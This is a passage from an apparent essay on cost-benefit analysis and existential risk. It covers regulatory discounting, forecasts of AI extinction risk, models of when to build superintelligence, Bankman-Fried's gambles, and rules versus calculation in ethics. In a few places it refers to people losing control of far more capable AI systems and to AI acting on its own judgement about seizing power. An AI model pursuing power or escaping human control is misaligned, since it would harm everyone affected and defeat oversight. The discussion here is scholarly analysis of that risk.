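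The weakest step is the estimate that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which rests on judgement rather than measurement. They ask readers to imagine the ways the decade might go, given what we know, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Break-even analysis relies less on this judgement, because it calculates how large an uncertain effect must be for a policy to pay for itself. On their conservative figures, the package pays for itself if it cuts the risk by 0.062 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,600, which is a thirtieth of the risk they estimate. If the true risk were a tenth of their estimate, the package would have to remove a third of it to pay for itself, which would be much harder to believe.

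Martin (2015) raises a different problem, which is that averting all of several possible catastrophes may not be worthwhile, even if averting each one would pass a cost-benefit test on its own. Shulman and Thornley give an example of how the benefits of measures can overlap. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak, if it happens, destroys humanity's long-term potential. The total risk is 1 per cent. Halving either probability cuts that risk by half a percentage point, but once one has been halved, halving the other cuts it by only a quarter of a point. Shulman and Thornley judge the whole package of measures at once, which avoids counting such benefits twice, but some of the measures might still not be worth their cost.

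They also prefer this argument to one based on future generations for political reasons. If the non-existence of future people would be an overwhelming loss, a government should impose extreme costs on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, but voters would soon remove a government that did so. They expect a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce the risk of extinction nearly as much, because the most effective measures already pass that test.

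Some projects, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilization, would do little for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund these according to how much citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. At $5 per American per year, that comes to $1.65 billion a year. But this method brings back scope insensitivity, which the value of a statistical life avoids. People who would pay $5 for refuges would probably pay about the same whether the refuges protected a thousand future generations or a million.

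### The rise and fall of the 2023 guidance

US agencies take their method from Circular A-4, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first issued in 2003. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced it with a version that set a default discount rate of 2 per cent and gave more weight to large, uncertain harms. OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) told agencies not to shorten an analysis just because later effects were uncertain. A footnote added that it "may be appropriate" to consider effects on future generations when a rule might prevent a catastrophe.

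GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023) notes that the new version also dropped the presumption of risk neutrality, a change that would have let analysts give extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes. The new version also asked agencies to prominently display important effects without a dollar value, which partly addresses Ackerman and Heinzerling's complaint.

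Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023), in *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, welcomed the draft's footnote but also asked OMB to set a minimum time frame, to state that "important" and "likely" effects include very improbable catastrophes, and to consider a discount rate of zero for irreversible harms. They also praised the British Treasury's guidance, which includes the chance of a devastating event in its discount rate. I think that praise is misplaced. The adjustment gives future benefits less weight because society may not survive to enjoy them. It treats catastrophe as a fixed background risk, so it gives officials no reason to reduce that risk.

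On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to withdraw the revised Circular A-4, which it did in February, according to Febrizio, Hay and Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) also restored the 1992 guidance on federal spending programmes. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) confirms that the 2003 circular again governs regulatory analysis. Cordes had reviewed the draft revision for OMB and thought a default discount rate of about 3 per cent was easier to defend than 2 per cent, partly because monetary policy had kept interest rates unusually low.

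The reversal makes little difference to Shulman and Thornley's package, since their cautious calculation already used a 7 per cent discount rate and counted only American lives. It matters far more for harms that occur in the distant future or outside the United States. The 2003 circular lets agencies add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule affects later generations, but its standard rates heavily discount those effects. It also directs agencies to focus on US residents and report effects on others separately, although Americans would be only about 4 per cent of those at risk in a global catastrophe.

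### Where numbers have drawn attention

Calculation has helped most with harms that are widespread, measurable and undramatic. In 1985 the EPA estimated that the benefits of cutting the lead in petrol by about 90 per cent would far exceed the cost, and an administration that was trying to reduce regulation required the cut. Sunstein gives a similar account of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. The EPA expected the treaty to prevent more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165, and estimated its benefits at about $3.6 trillion and its costs at $21 billion. Few people could have felt the difference between five million future deaths and fifty thousand.

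Ackerman, Heinzerling and Rachel Massey answered in 2005 that the case of lead also shows the limits of cost-benefit analysis. The EPA started cutting lead in the 1970s, when the data could not have supported such an analysis. Those cuts were part of the reason it had good evidence in 1985, and it might never have obtained that evidence if it had waited to act.

Cost-benefit analysis has handled catastrophes worse, because there is little data on them until it is too late to act. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, found no public regulatory analysis that tried to value pandemic mitigation, bioterrorism prevention or the regulation of hostile AI. Some of the climate models behind official estimates left out extreme warming, and the Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies round small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit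 Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls this a major blind spot, since standard techniques need probabilities that analysts can estimate with reasonable confidence.

One alternative is the precautionary principle, under which governments should act against extreme threats even when nobody knows how likely they are. Phillips-Robins rejects it because officials who say they cannot estimate a probability still have to act as if they had. For example, people who claim that nobody can estimate the probability of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow still take the train. He would keep the calculation but also require agencies to justify their decisions in words, since a tiny change in a guessed probability can reverse the result. Break-even figures, which show how much a rule would have to reduce a risk to justify its cost, fit this approach well. *U.S. Regulatory Updates to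 Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2023) points out that direct estimates of catastrophic risk may seem too speculative to survive official review, whereas an agency can give a break-even figure without claiming to know how much the rule will reduce the risk.

Missing data can't fully explain the neglect. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and the world has had about one pandemic that severe per century. Shulman and Thornley calculate that cutting the annual risk from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect the pandemic measures in their package to cost. The country spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019 and, by their account, has not raised spending on pandemic prevention much since. The arithmetic was simple and the disaster was recent, but politicians still had little to gain from preventing a pandemic that might not come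 for decades.

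## Does the case for acting on AI catastrophe depend on this arithmetic?

Shulman and Thornley argued for preventing catastrophes without relying on future generations, yet critics often describe worry about AI as a product of tiny probabilities and astronomical numbers. The fear is that everyone dies because people lose control of AI systems far more capable than themselves, or because someone uses such systems to make a devastating weapon. One argument for trying to prevent this counts all the people who might ever live, but another counts only those alive now and needs much less of the disputed arithmetic.

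### Future people and present people

Nick Bostrom has estimated that 10^52 people could live in the future if humanity reaches other stars and learns to run human minds on computers. In passages that the journalist Dylan Matthews quotes, Bostrom gives this estimate a 1 per cent chance of being correct. He concludes that cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. The quoted figures actually give

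10^52 × 0.01 × 10^−20 = 10^30 lives,

which is ten billion times more. Whether he made a slip or left a margin, his conclusion is the same either way. Numbers this large swamp almost any mistake in the other inputs.

The argument from present people uses smaller figures. About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so cutting the chance that they all die by 0.01 percentage points saves, on average,

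8.2 billion × 0.0001 = 820,000 lives.

By this count, Bostrom's 10^−20 reduction in risk would save less than a ten-billionth of a life in expectation. The argument therefore works only if the risk is sizeable and a realistic effort can reduce it.

This argument also relies on fewer moral assumptions. If a life is worth $10 million, a figure US agencies often use, cutting the risk of death by 0.01 percentage points is worth about $1,000 to each American, counting only the benefit to herself. If the cut costs less than that per person, everyone gains, so the argument doesn't require adding up benefits to different people.

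### Matthews and Alexander on made-up exponents

Matthews objected that the probabilities in Bostrom's kind of argument are invented. Giving $1,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute might cut the chance of extinction by 10^−17, which would save 10^35 future lives on average. The reduction might instead be 10^−66, which would save a hundred-trillionth of a life. He wrote that the argument requires us to know which figure is right, and that we don't know this.

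Scott Alexander (2015), in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, replied that we do know, because 10^−66 is not a believable probability for anything. Suppose, for example, that in one particular second a tornado sucks up an AI researcher (10^−12), a meteorite hits him (10^−16) and a terrorist bomb blows him up (10^−15). Trump and Sanders have also just fought an election (10^−4) and tied (10^−2), and the researcher has won the lottery twice running (10^−16). The combined probability is 10^−65, ten times the chance that Matthews was willing to consider for the donation. Alexander thinks rough numbers can usefully check an intuition if the conclusion would survive large errors in them, but people who add zeroes until the answer matches their first reaction lose that check.

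He is right about 10^−66 as the probability of an event. But a donation's value depends on the chance that it prevents extinction minus the chance that it helps cause it, for instance by speeding up dangerous research, and the difference between two believable probabilities can be as small as you like. Ruling out 10^−66 also doesn't establish 10^−17. With 10^52 lives at stake, any net chance above 10^−52 would save more than one life on average, but only someone who already accepts fanaticism would act on such odds.

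Alexander wrote that people concerned about AI seldom use this argument and don't depend on it. He gave less than a third of his own donations to reducing existential risk, and admitted he couldn't justify not giving more.

### One donor's share

Yudkowsky, who refuses to pay Pascal's mugger, denies that donating to reduce AI risk is a similar gamble. When many people contribute to a large effort that either succeeds or fails, each dollar raises the probability of success only slightly. He thinks the comparison with Pascal's wager would be fair only if the whole effort had a tiny chance of success.

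A calculation that counts only present lives can favour spending the money elsewhere, unlike the calculation with 10^52 lives. Suppose a $10 billion research programme would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. A $1,000 donation pays for a ten-millionth of the programme. If every dollar contributes equally, the donation cuts the risk by one in a billion and saves 8.2 present lives on average. The same money spent on mosquito nets, at $3,500 per child saved, would save about 0.3. But if the whole programme would cut the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, the donation saves 0.08 lives on average and the nets are better.

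She will still almost certainly make no difference. Someone who ignores all tiny probabilities could therefore advise her not to give, but would also have to advise most voters not to vote. A harder objection to answer is that nobody knows whether her money helps or harms. Safety research might make AI more useful and so speed up the development of dangerous systems. If such programmes have a 55 per cent chance of reducing the risk by one percentage point and a 45 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, her expected contribution falls by nine-tenths, to 0.8 lives. If the chances are equal, it falls to zero, however many people are at risk.

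### How large is the risk?

In a tournament in late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The Stanford economist Charles Jones also cites a later survey of more than 2,500 published AI researchers in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025).

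| Group | Median estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 3% | Middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 0.38% | Middle half from almost 0 to 1% |
| AI researchers in the survey published in 2024 | 5% or 10%, depending on the question | Means above 10% |

To save 820,000 lives on average, a programme would have to remove about 1/300 of a 3 per cent risk, 1/38 of a 0.38 per cent risk, or all of a 1 in 10,000 risk. Most people alive today will have died of other causes by 2100, so the argument based on saving present people also depends on how much of the risk falls in the next few decades.

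### Are the estimates too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on such figures at all. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because physics connects their impacts with the small ones already observed. Forecasters of AI extinction have no similar past events and no established theory to work from, so their numbers are guesses.

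A good record in other areas, such as predicting elections, can't show whether a forecaster's 1 per cent for extinction should have been one in a million. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high, partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to join the communities that make them.

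Narayanan and Kapoor add that policymakers don't know how to use these probability estimates. Lina Khan, as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called her view techno-optimistic because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. They would use that label only for an estimate about a thousand times lower. They conclude that governments should choose policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development.

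Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that numbers are clearer than words such as "negligible", and that changes in a forecast are informative. On Metaculus, the forecasting site where she worked, the predicted chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 70 per cent in February 2022, shortly before the invasion, while news articles contradicted one another. This is a good case for forecasting in general but a weaker one for forecasting extinction, because forecasters get no comparable feedback from events.

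Her other reply is more effective. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI would probably increase the risk. That is also a forecast, and she asks how large the increase would be. A reader of their essay similarly asked why a policy must help if the risk is negligible but need not help if the risk is high. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, a measure that cut it by a tenth would save 820,000 lives on average, yet their rule would reject the measure if it had no other benefits.

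A second reader pointed out that a government can't tell from an overall probability how much a policy would change the risk. If we were certain to deflect any asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but we would still have reason to watch for asteroids. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, likewise rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. A superforecaster who gives a figure of 0.38 per cent may already be assuming a great deal of safety work, in which case the figure is no reason to cut that work.

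### How much to spend

Jones calculates what a selfish population would spend on reducing the risk if it gave future generations no weight. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP because of a disease that killed around 0.3 per cent of them. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves. His condition for the best level of spending is

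share of GDP spent / share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and the value of life is in years of consumption. With 0.01, 1 per cent and 180, this gives 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8 per cent of GDP a year.

In the main version of his model, the risk is 1 per cent over ten years and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, or 8.3 per cent if the risk is half as large. If the risk is below about 0.24 per cent and everything else stays the same, the best amount is zero.

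The tournament's estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. If the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the AI experts' 3 per cent comes to nearly 0.4 per cent a decade, which would justify spending about 5 per cent of GDP. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent comes to 0.05 per cent a decade, which would justify no spending. Jones's figure for effectiveness is also a guess. Shulman and Thornley assume that each dollar in their package removes about ten times as large a share of the risk as Jones does, which is why a smaller programme can pass their test.

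### Growth against risk

The same arithmetic can favour building AI quickly, because AI may bring enormous benefits as well as danger. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone, and society has to decide when to stop.

One more year of AI adds 10 per cent to everyone's later consumption but carries a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies and loses those later years. Continuing is therefore worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times what people consume in it. Suppose a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption. If utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling adds the same amount, the ratio reaches ten when consumption is about 55 times its present level. That takes 40 years, and by then the chance that everyone has died is 33 per cent. According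 to a summary by SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, people with these preferences would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone for a 50-fold increase in consumption.

Utility might instead level off quickly, following 6.5 − 1/(2c²), where c is consumption and today's level is 1. The ratio would then reach ten after 2.4 years, when consumption is only 27 per cent higher and the total risk is 2.4 per cent. In a 2025 talk, Jones reported a similar fall in the acceptable risk, from 33 per cent to about 2 per cent, for more risk-averse people. These people and those with logarithmic utility can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether to stop within a few years or continue for decades.

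This caution depends on AI's benefits being extra consumption. Jones also found that if AI would lower death rates, large risks can be worth taking again, because the calculation then includes lives saved as well as lives lost.

### When to build superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops that possibility. This time he sets aside future generations and asks what would be best for people already alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it now rather than never therefore raises life expectancy if the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

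(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the expected share of people who die. The calculation would then approve of killing 97 people out of 100 so that the other three could live for 1,400 years each, because their total of 4,200 years is more than the 4,000 that all 100 would otherwise live. Most of us would find that monstrous, and the numbers are small enough to picture, so scope insensitivity can't explain our reaction. The model also counts each extra year as equally valuable. But Bostrom says few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years, and he goes on to consider more cautious versions of the model.

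He also considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. If m₀ is the present yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r the rate at which the risk falls, his formula implies that one should launch once the risk is down to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Beyond that point, more people die during another year's wait than the extra safety is expected to save. This gives the following waiting times:

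| Risk today | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

These waits are probably too short. Bostrom's model uses an annual death rate of 2.5 per cent, but the 170,000 deaths a day that he cites come to about 62 million a year, or 0.76 per cent of the world's population. With that lower rate, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about a decade.

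Counting future people changes the answer far more. If only present deaths count, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points. If 10^16 future lives also count, a cut of six in a billion is enough, unless waiting exposes humanity to other dangers. Bostrom acknowledges that his 2003 argument, which counted future people, could justify very long delays.

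He suggests "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it, when researchers can test the actual system. He warns that a badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries or become permanent, and says that his models don't by themselves support any policy. Olle Häggström still reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing ahead, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

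### Six weeks or three days?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

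The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks the estimate is slightly too low, but explains that the company's other research continues during the delay. He expects more from Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on better models. If the company kept this up, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

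Six weeks can be a large part of one company's lead and still make little difference to when the technology arrives. The figure of two and a half days also doesn't measure how much safer the model will be. If superintelligence would end all ordinary deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a generous assumption, a delay of that length would mean about 425,000 more deaths. The delay would still be worthwhile if the work on security and alignment cut the chance of everyone's death by more than about 1 in 20,000.

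Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement, whereas Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, the delay would lose about 620 million lives under the same generous assumption. Counting only people alive today, it would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than 7.6 percentage points to save more lives than it lost. The typical expert in the 2022 tournament put the whole risk lower than that, but someone who thinks that superintelligence would probably kill everyone could easily believe that a delay would reduce the risk by that much.

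## Should an agent act on the calculation when intuition objects?

Someone can believe that the best act is always the one with the highest expected value and still think that people should seldom calculate it. On this view, expected value is the standard of rightness, or what makes one act better than another, but the most successful decision procedure, or method of choosing, may be a habit or a rule.

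In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick took general happiness as the standard of right action, but thought people often produce more of it by aiming at something else. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare imagined an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no bias, who could calculate before every act. Hare thought ordinary people should mostly follow well-trained intuitions, and calculate only when deciding which intuitions to teach or when two of them conflict.

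Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and one of effective altruism's largest donors, described a rule of this kind in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022). He had no objection in principle to eating animals that had lived well. But when he tried to decide meal by meal, he kept ending up with steak sandwiches for six months, so he gave up meat altogether. The rule forbids some harmless meals, but by his own standard it worked better than judging each one.

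### Yudkowsky on means

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about acts that most people consider forbidden. He suspects that evolution gave humans a tendency to seize power while sincerely believing they are doing it for the group. If so, an ambitious man's feeling that the tribe would be better off under his rule is poor evidence that it would be.

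A man's conviction that seizing power would benefit his tribe can be poor evidence that it would. Suppose that only 10 out of 1,000 opportunities to seize power would benefit the tribe. The man recognizes all 10, but bias also convinces him that half of the other 990 would. He is then right in only 10 of the 505 cases where he is convinced, or about 2 per cent. Unless the benefits in those 10 cases are enormous, the tribe does better if he never seizes power.

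Yudkowsky's rule is therefore that you should not cheat to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so would benefit the tribe. He states it this strictly because people who are told to distrust what *seems* beneficial will answer that in their case it really is beneficial.

Yudkowsky also considers the footbridge case, in which killing one person is certain to save five. A human could reply that nobody with an untrustworthy brain can be that certain. He thinks this is a dodge, since every legal system in effect accepts that some innocent people will go to prison. He tries to keep to the ordinary prohibitions himself, and says he does not steal from banks to fund his altruistic projects. But he values the prohibitions for their results, and calls his position "reflective consequentialism". He would not impose them on a society of well-calibrated AIs, because he regards corruption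 by power as a biological adaptation that would not arise on its own in a well-designed AI.

The essay is compatible with "shut up and multiply" if people multiply the consequences of whole policies as well as single acts. In the example above, always refusing power is the better policy because it has the higher expected value. Choosing between two rescues breaks no prohibition, so the slogan still applies there. Yudkowsky's answer about the dust specks also fits if it is a judgement about which outcome is worse and not permission for a human being to torture someone.

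However, the slogan's conclusion now needs an exception. When lives are at stake, one should choose the option with the highest expected value unless it involves an act that people have good reason to forbid themselves. Applying this exception requires working out which acts those are, and Yudkowsky appeals to "historical statistics" on this point without giving any.

His exemption for AIs is also too hasty. A planner with no interest in power can still overlook a side effect or rely on a bad model, and a firm prohibition limits the damage from those mistakes too.

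### Double or nothing

In the same interview, Bankman-Fried said he felt strongly that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare. The economist Tyler Cowen then asked him about a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried wanted to assume the two Earths would not interact, since otherwise a second might not double the value, and he wondered how anyone could know the offer was real. With those caveats, he accepted the hypothetical. When Cowen objected that repeated bets would leave nothing, Bankman-Fried answered, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence."

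If one Earth is worth 1, each bet multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. The chance of still having anything after n bets is 0.51^n:

| Bets | Chance that anything is left | Earths if every bet succeeds | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 100 | About 6 in 10^30 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 7.24 |

Taking ten bets therefore raises the expected value by 22 per cent but almost certainly destroys the world. However many bets someone plans to make, adding one more raises the expected value, but a person who never stops is certain to lose everything eventually. Here, a series of bets that are each slightly better than even produces the long odds of fanaticism.

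In *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, Constantin asks which assumption we should give up, but wants to keep probabilities and calculated risks. We could drop the assumption that a second Earth is worth as much as the first. Under a square-root utility function, two Earths are worth 1.41, so a 51% chance of getting them is worth 0.51 × 1.41 = 0.72, less than the 1 we already have. More generally, if N Earths are worth N^b, anyone with b below about 0.97 refuses the first bet. People who apply the curve to a much larger total, such as everyone who has ever lived, might accept the first few bets, but they would stop once the prizes outgrew that total.

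This game also differs morally from Yudkowsky's rescue. If a lottery would otherwise decide which 400 of 500 people survive, gambling on saving all 500 improves everyone's chances. Cowen's game cuts the chance of survival for everyone alive from 100 to 51 per cent, and the benefits go to people on a second Earth who would otherwise never exist. Anyone who accepts the game must think that creating new lives can make up for ending existing ones. Someone who denies this can refuse the game and still gamble on saving the 500.

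FTX collapsed in November 2022, ten months after the interview. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy the following year, and he received a 25-year sentence. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026). The appeals court wrote that he had used FTX as his "personal piggy bank", spending customers' money on property, political contributions and investments while assuring them it was safe.

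The sentencing judge, Lewis Kaplan, connected Bankman-Fried's crimes with his bets. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) quotes a court reporter's account in which Kaplan described him as willing to stake all life on earth on a coin toss. Kaplan also said that the funds were not Bankman-Fried's to use, which comes much closer to explaining what was wrong, since stealing doesn't require a taste for risk and a trader can take wild risks with his own money without defrauding anyone.

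The interview may reveal something about Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk, but it does not show that he committed fraud because a calculation favoured it. An honest calculation might not have favoured fraud, since it would have had to include the customers' losses and the damage to every cause he supported. If he did commit fraud on the basis of a calculation, he made the error Yudkowsky had described in 2008.

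### The pond again

In *The Callousness Objection* (2019), Andreas Mogensen discusses a case, based on Singer's drowning child, in which calculation seems callous even though nobody commits a crime. According to the paper's summary on PhilPeople, reasoning like Singer's seems to require us to let the child in the pond drown if we could then save more lives by donating.

Suppose a woman passing the pond is wearing a $7,000 watch that she is about to sell to buy mosquito nets. The water would ruin it, and she has no time to take it off. At $3,500 for each child saved, selling the watch would save two children. Most people would still be horrified if she left the child in the pond to drown. Scope insensitivity can't easily explain that reaction, because anyone can grasp the difference between one child and two.

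A consequentialist can reply that most real people could save the child and still donate something else, though this doesn't help if the watch is all the agent has to give. The consequentialist can also imagine all three children in view. If one child were drowning in a near pond and two in a farther one, and the agent could reach only one pond in time, most of us would want her to run to the two. Perhaps the original case horrifies us only because the other children are out of sight. This reply has some force, but it leaves out the uncertainty of the donation and the possibility that being the only person who can help creates a special duty.

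The reply from character relies on the difference between a standard for judging acts and a procedure for choosing them. Someone who could calmly watch a child drown would probably be a worse neighbour, parent and donor over a lifetime, which is a good reason to cultivate the impulse to rescue the child without doing sums. But by the consequentialist's standard, the woman who ruins her watch to save the child still does the wrong thing, although for admirable reasons. Parfit called this "blameless wrongdoing". The reply will therefore not satisfy people who think she acts rightly.

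An agent can accept a strict duty to rescue someone in front of them and a more flexible duty to give to charity. This position rejects the premise that outcomes always matter more than how we reach them, but it doesn't imply that 2,000 distant lives matter as much as 200,000. After the rescue, the agent still has reason to choose the charity that saves more lives.

### Williams on integrity

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams objected to what calculation demands of the person who acts on it. In one of his examples, George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, can take a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic scientist will take it and do more harm. In another, Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to release nineteen if Jim shoots one himself.

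Utilitarianism implies that George should take the job and Jim should shoot, and Williams thought the answer about Jim was probably right. He objected that utilitarians treat both answers as obvious. Under utilitarianism, a person's deepest commitments are one more item in a total, and he must abandon them whenever other people's plans shift the total against them. Williams thought this attacked a person's integrity, because George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is, and he has a special responsibility for what *he* does.

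Peter Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) offers the best-known consequentialist reply. Railton describes a husband, Juan, who could spend money to visit his unhappy wife or give it to charity. Juan visits her because he loves her, not because he has calculated that the visit is best. But he would try to change how he lives if he came to believe that such attachments did more harm than good. Even if giving the money to charity would have done more good this time, he may still have the character that consequentialism recommends.

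Railton's account shows that a consequentialist need not be cold or distracted by calculation. It is a less complete answer to Williams when the person has already done the calculation. George knows that refusing will lead to more weapons, so he can't keep his commitment by not thinking about the consequences. A consequentialist can point out that the people those weapons would kill have commitments too. In Jim's case, the villagers beg him to accept. If he picks the victim at random, each villager's chance of survival rises from zero to 95 per cent. That gives Jim a powerful reason to shoot, but it doesn't make his horror a mistake.

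Williams also criticized the separation of standards from procedures. Sidgwick had accepted that it might be best if only a few people knew the true standard and everyone else followed simpler rules. Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. This separation can also be unstable within one person. If Jim believes his aversion to killing is merely a useful habit, he may lose it just when he needs it. Yudkowsky's argument partly avoids this problem because it is public. It gives people a reason to keep a rule, and they can remember that reason when they are tempted to break the rule.

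### Combining calculation with other guides

One compromise is to use calculation to choose causes and rules to limit means. The conservation fund's director could compare nets with lobbying by expected value, but refuse to bribe legislators for either. Bankman-Fried could have used arithmetic to choose pandemic preparedness, which he favoured in the interview, but the rules would have forbidden him to pay for it with customers' deposits. The weakness of this approach is that rules about fraud and violence do not cover the woman at the pond, so it also needs rules that impose positive duties.

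People can extend the list through reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's term for adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. Someone who finds Cowen's game intolerable might give up the claim that value has no limit but keep the verdict that saving an expected 450 lives is better than saving 400. Yudkowsky describes a similar process of "renormalizing" intuitions in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*. But careful people can reach different equilibria, and a person who must act today may not have reached one.

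MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, recommend by default that someone unsure which moral theory is true choose the option with the highest "expected choiceworthiness". An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it. To find the expected value, one multiplies the option's choiceworthiness on each theory by one's credence in that theory (how likely one thinks it is to be true), then adds the results.

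Suppose an executive has 80 per cent credence in a theory that counts only outcomes and 20 per cent in one that also condemns theft. Stealing to fund a charity scores +10 on the first and −100 on the second. Its expected choiceworthiness is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12,

so he should not steal, even though he thinks the theory that favours theft is probably true. But if the charity would do ten times as much good and the wrong of stealing stayed the same, the total would be +60. Large enough stakes can therefore outweigh the prohibition. If the second theory instead gave theft an infinitely negative score, even a tiny credence in it would always decide the matter.

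The calculation also assumes that the two theories share a scale. MacAskill and colleagues accept that some theories rank options without measuring how much better one is than another, and they handle those theories by analogy with voting. Weighing theories is a reasonable way to take a persistent objection seriously without giving it a veto. It protects less well against self-deception, because the person tempted to steal also chooses the credences and the scores.

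### Judgement and rules in language models

Developers of AI systems face the same choice between judgement and rules. In the January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic mostly describes considerations for Claude to weigh, much as one trusts an experienced professional to work without a checklist. But unlike Yudkowsky in 2008, Anthropic also applies some absolute prohibitions to an AI. It keeps these "hard constraints" for some especially high-stakes behaviour because firm rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, though it acknowledges that rules can work badly in situations nobody foresaw.

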